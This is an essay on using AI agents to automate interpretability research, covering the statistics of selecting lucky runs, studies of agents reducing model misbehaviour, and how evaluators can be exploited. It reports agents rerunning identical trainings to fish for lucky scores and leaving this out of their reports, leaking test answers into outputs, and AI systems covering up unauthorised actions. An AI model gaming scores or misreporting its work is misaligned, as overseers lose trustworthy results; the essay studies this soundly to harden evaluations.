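Suppose an agent tries N changes to an SAE recipe, and none of them has any effect. Each score is then the recipe's true score plus some luck, which varies between training runs with a standard deviation σ. If the luck follows a normal distribution, the chance that one score is less than x standard deviations above the true score is Φ(x), the normal distribution function. The best score is below that level only if all N scores are, so with independent runs

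P(best score is below x) = Φ(x)^N

One variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations too high. With 100 variants, the chance that none of them does is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Averaging over all possible values of the best score gives its expected lead over the true score:

| Variants tried | Expected lead of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |
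| 10,000 | 3.85σ |

A simple argument shows how fast the lead grows. Measure luck in standard deviations and call the best variant's luck M. For any positive t, e^(tM) is one of the N terms that make up the sum of e^(t × luck) over all the variants, so it can't exceed that sum. The sum's average is N e^(t²/2). Because the exponential function curves upwards, e^(t × average M) is at most the average of e^(tM), and therefore

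average M ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2

The right side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N), which gives average M ≤ √(2 ln N). The lead keeps growing as N increases, but slowly.

Suppose the true F1 is 0.88 and scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 100 variants that make no real difference will score about 0.905, which looks like a gain of 0.025. If that variant is retrained with a new random seed and scored on new data, its expected score is 0.88. The false gain appears even though the agent hasn't cheated or made a mistake.

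A lucky score can also hide real progress. An agent that keeps only changes that set a new record now has to beat 0.905. If it finds a change that raises average F1 to 0.89, a single run has about a 7% chance of beating that score, so the agent will probably reject the change.

In practice, some variants really are better. If the variants' true effects have a standard deviation τ, the share of the winner's apparent gain that should survive a new test is

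τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = 0.005 and σ = 0.01, this is one-fifth. The best of 100 variants appears to gain 0.028, of which 0.0056 is real. An agent with the same computing budget could instead try 25 variants four times each. Averaging four runs halves σ, so half of the apparent gain is real. The best of the 25 then has a real gain of about 0.007, more than the best of the 100.

Luck probably can't explain most of Chanin's result. For the best of 100 attempts to raise F1 by 0.09 through luck alone, scores from identical runs would need a standard deviation of about 0.036, and a benchmark that noisy would hardly be able to rank SAEs. But the gain from a minor change, such as reweighting the samples, could easily be luck, and Chanin agreed in the comments that the study probably had a lot of noise. A commenter pointed out that the last improvement in one of Karpathy's runs was a change of random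 seed.

The bigger concern about Chanin's run is that the gain may hold only on SynthSAEBench. Training again with new seeds would show whether the agent had been lucky, but a test on different data is needed to show whether LISTA happened to suit the way SynthSAEBench generates its features.

Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe with 100 seeds and picked the seed that did best in validation. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average, though the median reduction was only 0.003. Someone deploying the probe keeps the benefit of a lucky seed because the trained probe stays the same, but it doesn't help someone looking for a better way to train probes, because the next person will start from another seed.

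### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

The most favourable evidence comes from outside interpretability. Chen and colleagues asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

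For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their methods' scores on three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. An agent therefore gains little by improving on two benchmarks and neglecting the third.

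The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. Chen and colleagues list 221 attempts on sycophancy and 44 on reward hacking. Typically there were about 150 attempts. With that many, luck alone would make the best score about 2.6 standard deviations too high, and Chen and colleagues say that the percentages above are biased upward.

The study is convincing because of the testing that followed. Each of the ten failures had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method did better than the original model on all ten. If the methods had been worthless, the chance of ten improvements out of ten would have been about one in a thousand. The researchers then used the held-out results to pick a method for further tests, so those results could no longer serve as an unbiased final check on it. They used Petri for that check, an auditing system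 in which a language model invents new scenarios and talks to the model being tested over several turns. The chosen methods did better than the original model in almost every comparison, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

When agents optimized only one benchmark, the result didn't generalize. This supports building evaluators with several different scores rather than just one.

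Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience of these failures to propose methods. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see results and revise their ideas, while the agents could do so more than a hundred times. So the comparison shows the advantage of fast feedback more than it shows who has better ideas. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

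The agents did some damage that the checks did not catch. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but their tests could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten cases.

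In an earlier experiment, Anthropic scored nine Claude agents on how close their methods brought a model to one trained on correct labels. The agents did much better than human researchers, but according to The Decoder, the effect vanished when Anthropic tried the winning method on its production models, which shows why transfer needs testing. In the later study, Claude Sonnet 5 had more success with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet's best training data raised that model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. However, Sonnet was optimizing Petri scores directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

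### When a metric wasn't enough

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gave agents a metric and a harder task, which was to invent a language-model training method that improved on a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The first two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, hadn't seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours.

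Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol achieved at most 15% of SDPO's gain when adjusted for its slower training, or 35% on a generous reading. It seemed to have copied earlier methods.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its own out. The agents were deliberately using the selection effect: running the same worthless method ten times should raise the best score by 1.54 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating and found the same behaviour in 26 of those. One of their agents called it "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

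A lack of good ideas doesn't fully explain the poor results. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched its results. Astra came closest, with a partial reimplementation. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but gave up after several bad results, possibly because noisy scores can make a search reject real improvements.

InnovationEval tests only one invention so far, so the 15% isn't a general measure of what agents can do. Chen and colleagues' agents did much better with less computing power. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes about 75 GPU-hours, a fortieth of what Epoch allowed. But these agents had the advantage of running short experiments and starting with models that had a lot of room for improvement, while Epoch's agents had to beat a method that experts had already refined.

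SAE research looks more like the favourable case on both counts. SynthSAEBench gives a result in 20 minutes, and a commenter on Chanin's post suggested that the agent did well partly because few people had worked on the problem. If so, agents should find easy gains soon after researchers release a new interpretability evaluator, and progress may slow once agents have found them.

Agents also need to be able to measure what the evaluator will score. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, they could see which texts activated a feature but couldn't try steering the model with it. The features they chose separated texts nearly as well as the experts' features but were much worse for steering. The lack of a steering tool may not fully explain this gap, since experts also chose some of their features from activations. Repeating the benchmark with a steering tool for the agents would be an easy way to find out.

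### When a language model gives the score

Repeating an experiment reduces the effect of training luck, which varies from run to run, but an LLM judge's errors repeat. If a judge scores long explanations too highly, averaging 100 of its scores won't remove that bias. An agent can also exploit the bias, as Pfau warned.

*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search. The agents worked on a different kind of interpretability, designing small models for tabular data instead of explaining an existing network, but their score is close to one that somebody might use for explanations. Each model had to print a description of itself. GPT-4o read only the description and answered questions such as what the model would predict for a particular input. A program compared its answers with the correct ones, so GPT-4o acted more as a test reader than as a judge of quality. The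 agents tried to raise the share of correct answers while keeping the models' predictions accurate.

The development set had 43 questions and the held-out set had 157. Some models did well on the development questions and much worse on the held-out ones. Singh and colleagues read these models' descriptions and found that many contained the answers to the development questions, which the agents' instructions prohibited. This was most obvious with Codex at its highest reasoning setting. For the other models, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.65, so most of the search had produced more general improvements.

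Singh and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and got similar scores, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85. This suggests that the models' descriptions didn't depend on a quirk of GPT-4o. Switching models wouldn't have exposed the copied answers, because any capable model can find an answer that is already in the text.

In eight of the ten high-scoring models that Singh and colleagues examined, the agent had designed what the model displays separately from how it predicts. One model printed a straight-line effect for each input but predicted with a more complicated curve. A straight line can be a reasonable summary of a curve, and many of the questions compared the printed version with the model's predictions. But the agent had no reason to keep the two close in cases the questions didn't cover. An agent explaining a language model could likewise be rewarded for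 a simple account that is right only where the evaluator checks.

The new models did help other agents analyse data, raising their average scores by 8% to 73%. GPT-4o graded that work too, by comparing it with expert analyses, so the scores aren't a fully independent check.

### Making a score harder to exploit

Hiding the test questions is the most basic defence, but these cases suggest it isn't enough. If an agent can submit 1,000 attempts to a hidden test and see each score, it can still pick one that scored well by luck. Singh and colleagues suggest giving agents access only through an interface that conceals the questions and answers. Limiting the number of submissions would also help, as would a final test that nobody uses until the search is over. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with this kind of final test. Before a search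 starts, a separate agent checks that the program scoring the attempts and the program scoring the winner are independent and use different data.

Using several evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of m judges all have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, the error of their average has variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging three judges reduces the typical error by only 18% compared with one judge, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 29%. Language models trained on similar text may well share preferences, so adding a fourth judge would probably help less than adding a different kind of test, such as an experiment on the network.

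New testbeds guard against methods that suit one benchmark too well, so Chanin planned to build a varied set. Researchers could keep some of the settings secret and generate new data from them after the agent has finished. Methods would still need testing on real language models, but researchers could afford this by testing only the variants that do best on the secret settings. If each real test cost $1,000, testing the best five of 100 variants would cost $5,000 instead of $100,000.

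People also need to read the winning method. Chen and colleagues made their agents describe each method before seeing its result, so that they couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A second model compared the description with the code, which would help against reports like those in InnovationEval. The methods still got more complicated as the search went on. Lange and colleagues' system tries to make such methods easier to understand by removing one change at a time and measuring what each contributes, using several seeds if necessary.

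The final evolved probe used complicated gating, and some late programs contained comments about "Holographic Attention", probably because the prompt had asked for crazy ideas. The early program was much simpler. It combined several signals, each the strongest found anywhere in the prompt rather than an average that a long prompt could dilute. Kramár and colleagues had developed a similar design themselves and could explain why it should work on long prompts. But its 42% miss rate on jailbreaks would still have been easy to overlook without a jailbreak test.

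## The objection that evaluators steer research toward what can be measured

Adding a jailbreak test to an evaluator is easy once somebody has thought of jailbreaks. The broader objection to putting evaluators first is that a whole field may drift towards whatever it can already test. People who raise it can mean any of four things:

- Researchers choose problems that have scores and neglect more important ones that don't.
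- A proxy metric gradually replaces the understanding it stood for.
- New concepts go unrewarded because no score exists for them yet.
- High scores make people confident about dangers that nobody measured.

A reply to one of these often doesn't answer the others. For example, a field could divide its effort sensibly between scored and unscored problems and still trust a high score too much.

### What draws researchers to a problem

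The claim that researchers will choose the wrong problems assumes that they prefer work where they can show progress, that problems without scores matter at least as much as those with scores, and that effort on scored problems comes at the expense of the rest.

The preference seems real, and it even affects which score researchers use. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Leo Gao, 2025) reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers can devise, so the field has to use weaker ones. Researchers have little incentive to adopt a slightly stricter test, because their results will look no more impressive than earlier work. Gao thinks the solution is social, and that the field should value rigour much more.

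The objection assumes that scored work draws researchers away from other questions. This is less certain if agents do the scored work. Once an agent can raise a score overnight, researchers gain little reputation by raising it by hand, so they have a reason to move to questions that evaluators can't score. But agents still take resources from other research, because they use computing power that other projects want and people have to read what they produce.

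The best reply is that other influences, such as striking demonstrations, steer research when there are no evaluators. The Information, in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. During those talks, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata. Such interest can bring money and staff to a line of research that other researchers still dispute.

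Immediate needs also influence what researchers work on, as they have at Anthropic's interpretability team. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand networks fully by decomposing them into components and describing how the components interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what a model is thinking at different levels of abstraction.

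Lindsey's main reason is that safety work now needs interpretability. Models have become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what reasoning led to these actions. Lindsey adds that Anthropic needs interpretability to predict how its training will affect its models' alignment.

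None of these reasons involves a leaderboard. They are good reasons, and a need is usually closer to what people care about than a proxy metric is. But Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains, so two of the best-known teams have now moved people away from fully reverse-engineering networks. If agents had a trustworthy score for explanations of mechanisms, they could continue that work while people dealt with the emergencies. Judging by these cases, I think the way researchers choose problems is a reason to build evaluators for neglected problems as well as popular ones.

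### When the number replaces the understanding

Proxy metrics can also fail when everyone is working on the right problem. A metric may track understanding well among the methods that existed when people chose it, but stop tracking it as people search for higher scores.

For some time, SAE research used a metric called loss recovered, which makes SAEs look better than they are. An SAE that raises a language model's prediction loss from 2 to 2.4 can still score 95%, because the metric compares that increase with the much larger increase from setting the activations to zero.

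Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, objected that this hides how much damage the SAE does. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. To see how both descriptions can be true, suppose that no amount of training brings the loss below 1.6, and that the excess over 1.6 halves each time developers use 100 times more computing power, which is roughly how published scaling laws behave. If the SAE doubles the excess from 0.4 to 0.8, it undoes a hundredfold increase in computing power.

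Gao agreed in the replies that loss recovered gives misleadingly large numbers, and proposed also measuring how well people can explain each feature. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out that the right scaling curve is hard to find, and thought researchers didn't know how to evaluate an SAE's quality.

People have twice corrected the field's metrics by asking what the number meant. Pfau's forecast already uses the stricter unit when it describes a good outcome as leaving one order of magnitude of computing power unexplained, and SAEBench later showed that better reconstruction didn't reliably make SAEs better at other things. One could take this exchange as evidence that the field corrects its metrics, but an agent told to raise loss recovered would have had no reason to ask what that number meant.

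### Furman and the missing leaderboard

The researcher Zach Furman has argued that understanding deep learning isn't "a leaderboard sport". Much of his argument is about the harm of not having evaluators, even though it sounds like an argument against them.

Furman argues that public benchmarks eliminate bad ideas in research on making models more capable, so researchers there can use weak statistics, move fast and still end up with something that works. Interpretability researchers picked up the same habits without the benchmarks. Furman's examples are saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered), attempts to assign a concept to each neuron, and SAEs. Each became popular, then stalled when follow-up work found that much of the insight was noise, easy to fake or true only in selected cases. Furman concedes that this may be a bit harsh on SAEs, which could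 still hold some promise.

A study of the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, shows how easily a measurable effect can be mistaken for an explanation. The study applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the chip, including deleting transistors one at a time, and found some whose removal stopped only the game *Donkey Kong* from starting. A neuroscientist might call these the *Donkey Kong* transistors, but each does something much more basic that the game happens to depend on. Engineers can tell that this explanation is wrong because they know exactly how the chip works, but nobody knows a language model that well.

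One of InterpBench's creators replied that the obvious remedy is to test methods on networks whose structure is known, as the microprocessor study itself recommended. Those networks would still need to be realistic enough, but researchers could improve them over time.

Furman agreed that this was valuable but saw a dilemma. Researchers who train a network in a realistic way can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, it may no longer resemble an ordinary network. Researchers can't trust such a benchmark enough to let it replace careful science, so raising a score on InterpBench isn't like raising one on a test of general knowledge.

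I would give Furman's position more weight for tests of mechanisms than for tests of behaviour. Pfau's brute-force tests use ordinary language models, so the network is realistic, the answer is reliable and the dilemma doesn't arise. However, these tests don't directly show how the network works.

Another commenter thought that predicting behaviour was a poor goal because people can already run a network to see what it does. The commenter thought the real question was whether a model is scheming, and that nobody can make gradual progress on it because either you know or you don't. The commenter also doubted that scheming was the main danger from AI, or that a lack of interpretability was what stopped people from detecting it.

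Running the network is a serious alternative to interpretability methods, so a good evaluator compares them with it. But running the network shows only what the model does on the inputs somebody tries, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The claim about gradual progress also seems wrong. A detector that catches 60% of planted schemers is better than one that catches 30% with the same number of false alarms, even if neither can settle whether a particular model is scheming.

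If Furman is right, though, automation will save less time than we might expect from a high benchmark score. Careful science means running controls, repeating experiments and looking for results that would refute an idea. Agents can do a lot of this, but someone still has to decide which controls are right, even when the agents score well.

### Scores for people who want full understanding

Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, wants both to understand networks completely and to have scores, although one might expect researchers with the first goal to be the most hostile to scores. Gao compares understanding a model's mechanisms to using a debugger, which lets a programmer stop a program and look inside it. A programmer with a debugger may notice several wrong assumptions at once, instead of inserting lines that print a few values and learning only a little from each experiment. Gao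 also thinks methods that we understand are more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before they fail.

Gao describes two kinds of test that could measure progress:

- **Feature quality.** Somebody writes an explanation of when a feature activates. A simulator uses the explanation to guess the activations, and the guesses replace the real ones. If the explanation is right, the model should work about as well as before.
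- **Circuit faithfulness.** Researchers replace activations with others that, according to the explanation, should make no difference. This is called causal scrubbing. If the model gets worse, the explanation has left something out.

These tests are strict because a wrong explanation breaks something, but they can be too strict to guide a search. Suppose that replacing each feature reduces the remaining performance by 1%. After 1,000 replacements, about 0.004% of the original performance is left (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), and improving one explanation makes no visible difference. Replacing ten features would leave 90%, and replacing 100 would leave 37%. An agent could start with ten and replace more as its explanations improved, which resembles Gao's description of progress as moving to stronger and stronger metrics.

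Gao's evidence that this is possible comes from OpenAI's work on circuit sparsity, in which researchers train models to have small circuits. The circuit for indirect object identification contains over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. The sparse models' circuits for behaviours of similar complexity use about six channels and neurons. Gao's team also used a somewhat stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text. Averages over similar sentences would still carry some information about the task.

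Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the sparse models are new and were built to be easy to interpret. Gao guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models, and thinks researchers could get a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, if they design good metrics and keep improving their results on them.

One commenter doubted that the goal makes sense, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. To answer even one question about the model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter couldn't see why the programme should count as different from DeepMind's if its goal is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give.

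That criticism applies to full understanding as the end goal. It matters less for the choice of evaluator, where Gao and Pfau disagree on a more practical point. Pfau would give a high score to any white-box method that predicts behaviour efficiently, while Gao would require the explanation itself to pass the test. With Gao's kind of score, a proxy is less likely to replace understanding, but agents may find the score much harder to raise.

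### What happened to solved problems in mathematics

For generations, mathematics had one of the best proxy metrics in science, because the solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, and the best ones eventually reached textbooks. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI could now solve major open problems in many fields, but they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They worry that large numbers of true-or-false answers, often published in a rush, will cut short the work of discussing and simplifying ideas.

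The proxy worked partly because people solved the problems. Someone who settled a famous problem almost always came to understand something new and could then explain it to others. AI weakened this link between solving a problem and understanding it, even though the proofs are just as correct.

An interpretability evaluator could have the same problem. Researchers may check that a score correlates with understanding on methods designed by people, then give the score to agents whose methods score well for other reasons. Interpretability scores are also much less reliable than a proof, which makes the problem worse. But a monitor that catches a model's misbehaviour is useful even if nobody fully understands how the monitor works.

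Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disputes the medallists' argument in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that understanding is what matters but argues that people's idea of it changes. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, even though it takes up thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb. AI's results may similarly need many people to interpret them. That seems reasonable for interpretability too, but it takes time, which a developer deciding whether to release a model may not have.

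### An evaluator fixed in 2021

It is hard to know how many new concepts a score would discourage, because nobody can list the ideas that researchers failed to have. A rough test is to ask whether an evaluator fixed in 2021 would have rewarded the discovery of superposition or induction heads if agents as good as today's had spent the next few years trying to raise its score.

Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. By 2023 it was central to the field, and Olah (2023) described Anthropic's research as focused on resolving it in *Interpretability Dreams*. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting C after A B C A B.

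A natural evaluator in 2021 would have scored labels for neurons. A method would name the concept that each neuron detects, and a program would check how well the name predicts which inputs activate the neuron. This is the wrong task if features overlap, because one neuron then takes part in many features. A researcher who realised this could not have submitted the finding, because the evaluator would have accepted only labels. An agent would have scored better by writing longer labels, such as "legal Latin, or cats, or phone numbers".

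The experiments behind superposition would also have scored zero. Researchers trained tiny networks on artificial features and found that, when the features were rare, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. An agent rewarded for labelling a language model's neurons would have had no reason to train a toy network.

The case for the opposite answer starts from a better evaluator. Suppose methods had to remove one concept from a network and leave the others intact, and the network stored three features in two neurons:

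| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Deleting neuron 1 removes feature 1 and leaves most of feature 2. Deleting neuron 2 makes features 2 and 3 identical. So deleting a neuron can't remove feature 2 alone. Removing the direction (−0.5, 0.87) eliminates feature 2 and leaves features 1 and 3 at 87% of their strength, pointing in opposite directions. Methods based on neurons would therefore have reached a limit that an agent could have passed by trying directions.

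Sparse dictionaries are older than language models, and Chanin's agent found LISTA in a 2010 paper, so an agent in this imaginary 2021 might have trained an SAE just because it was trying everything, without understanding why it would work. The evaluator would have rewarded the SAE but not the idea of superposition. That idea was valuable in itself, though, and it later led to a new evaluator, SynthSAEBench, whose features overlap because its designers knew about superposition.

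Whether an evaluator would have rewarded the discovery of induction heads depends on what methods had to predict. If the task was to predict a model's next word, the discovery would have earned little credit, since anyone can see from the outputs that models continue repeated sequences. It would have scored well if the task was to predict which attention heads a small model needs to continue those sequences. The heads work as a pair, so a method that had found the mechanism would correctly predict that deleting either one breaks the ability.

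Neither evaluator would have counted the discovery's effect on model design. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford, credits induction heads with leading to better state space models, including H3 and BASED. These language models compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory. Here too, researchers turned a new concept into a score. H3's designers tested earlier state space models on a small copying task based on induction heads, found that they did badly, and changed the design.

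A more recent example follows the same order. Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which shows the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian describes how small changes in some activations affect later ones, and the J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in a text. Some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) therefore grouped the activations into clusters, fitted a Jacobian to each one and learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, the new version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or another improved version. Agents could plausibly take over this kind of refinement, but somebody had to invent the lens first.

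I think a fixed evaluator that tested interventions would probably have rewarded much of what these concepts made possible, but little of the work that produced them. This is a good reason not to freeze an evaluator for years or judge all research by it.

### Dangers outside the test

A high score can also mislead the people who use a method, but only if the evaluator did not test for a particular danger and someone treats the score as if it covered that danger.

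Pfau's example of a scheming model meets the first two conditions. Suppose agents develop a method for decomposing the model by raising the method's score on inputs of up to 10,000 tokens, but the model has a goal that it pursues over 100,000 tokens. The structures that represent the goal may do very little on the shorter inputs, so the decomposition could leave them out without lowering its score.

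Now suppose that auditors think there's a 10% chance of such a goal. They know that the method finds 95% of goals planted in short tasks and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing in this model. If it worked as well for long-term goals, the chance of a hidden goal would now be

0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%

But if it finds only 10% of long-term goals, the 0.05 should be 0.9 and the chance is still about 9%, so the auditors would underestimate the risk by a factor of 16.

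A defender of evaluators can answer that experts who inspect a model by hand and find nothing may create just as much false confidence. An evaluator at least has a range that other people can see and question. Researchers could also plant goals that play out over 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens. If a method's success rate at finding them fell from 95% to 85% and then 70%, nobody should trust it at 100,000 tokens.

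I find this reply only partly convincing. It works for length because Pfau has already pointed out that length might matter. It can't help with a difference nobody has thought of, and a steady success rate up to 40,000 tokens doesn't rule out a sudden failure beyond that.

Using a method can also make it less reliable. One commenter on Gao's post worried that acting on a signal from inside a model could favor models in which whatever produces the signal is hidden. This should happen more slowly when developers choose between methods by their scores than when they train a model directly against the signal. The commenter thought that full understanding might be harder to evade and might let developers correct the cause of a problem, but this is still a hope.

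### Safeguards and what they cost

Developers can retire a benchmark when it stops being informative, for instance when public scores keep rising but scores on a hidden test don't. The cost of replacing it depends on where the new benchmark's answers come from. A new set of networks like InterpBench's would take a few hundred GPU-hours. A set of 200 cases that needed expert checking would be much more expensive, since the checking alone would take 440 hours if the experts worked as fast as those in Bai and colleagues' study. Retiring a benchmark also makes it harder to compare new methods with old ones, unless researchers rerun the best old methods on the new benchmark.

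Funders and research teams can reserve some effort for work that isn't scored. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* puts full-time researchers in that area at 100 to 200, so reserving a fifth would mean 20 to 40 people. They could run something like the toy experiments on superposition, but they would be working under the conditions that Furman blames for weak findings, and some would spend years on ideas that turn out to be wrong. Asking them to state in advance which result would change their minds would help a little, although that's hard to do early in exploratory work. They also wouldn't be available to investigate the misbehaviour that worries Lindsey.

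Evaluators could instead score surprising findings later, based on what other people do with them. Induction heads would have scored well once they had helped someone build a better state space model. But a reward that arrives after two years is useless to an agent that runs 100 experiments a night. Counting how many papers use an idea would also be a mistake, because SAEs would have scored extremely well in 2024, shortly before DeepMind decided that they didn't justify so much of the field's effort.

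In a faster version, researchers would give a new finding to half of a group of agents and see whether those agents solve unfamiliar problems more often than the other half. This could become expensive, because researchers would need about 385 runs in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. The test would also favour findings that agents can use straight away. It might have undervalued superposition, which became much more useful after researchers had built SAEs to deal with it.
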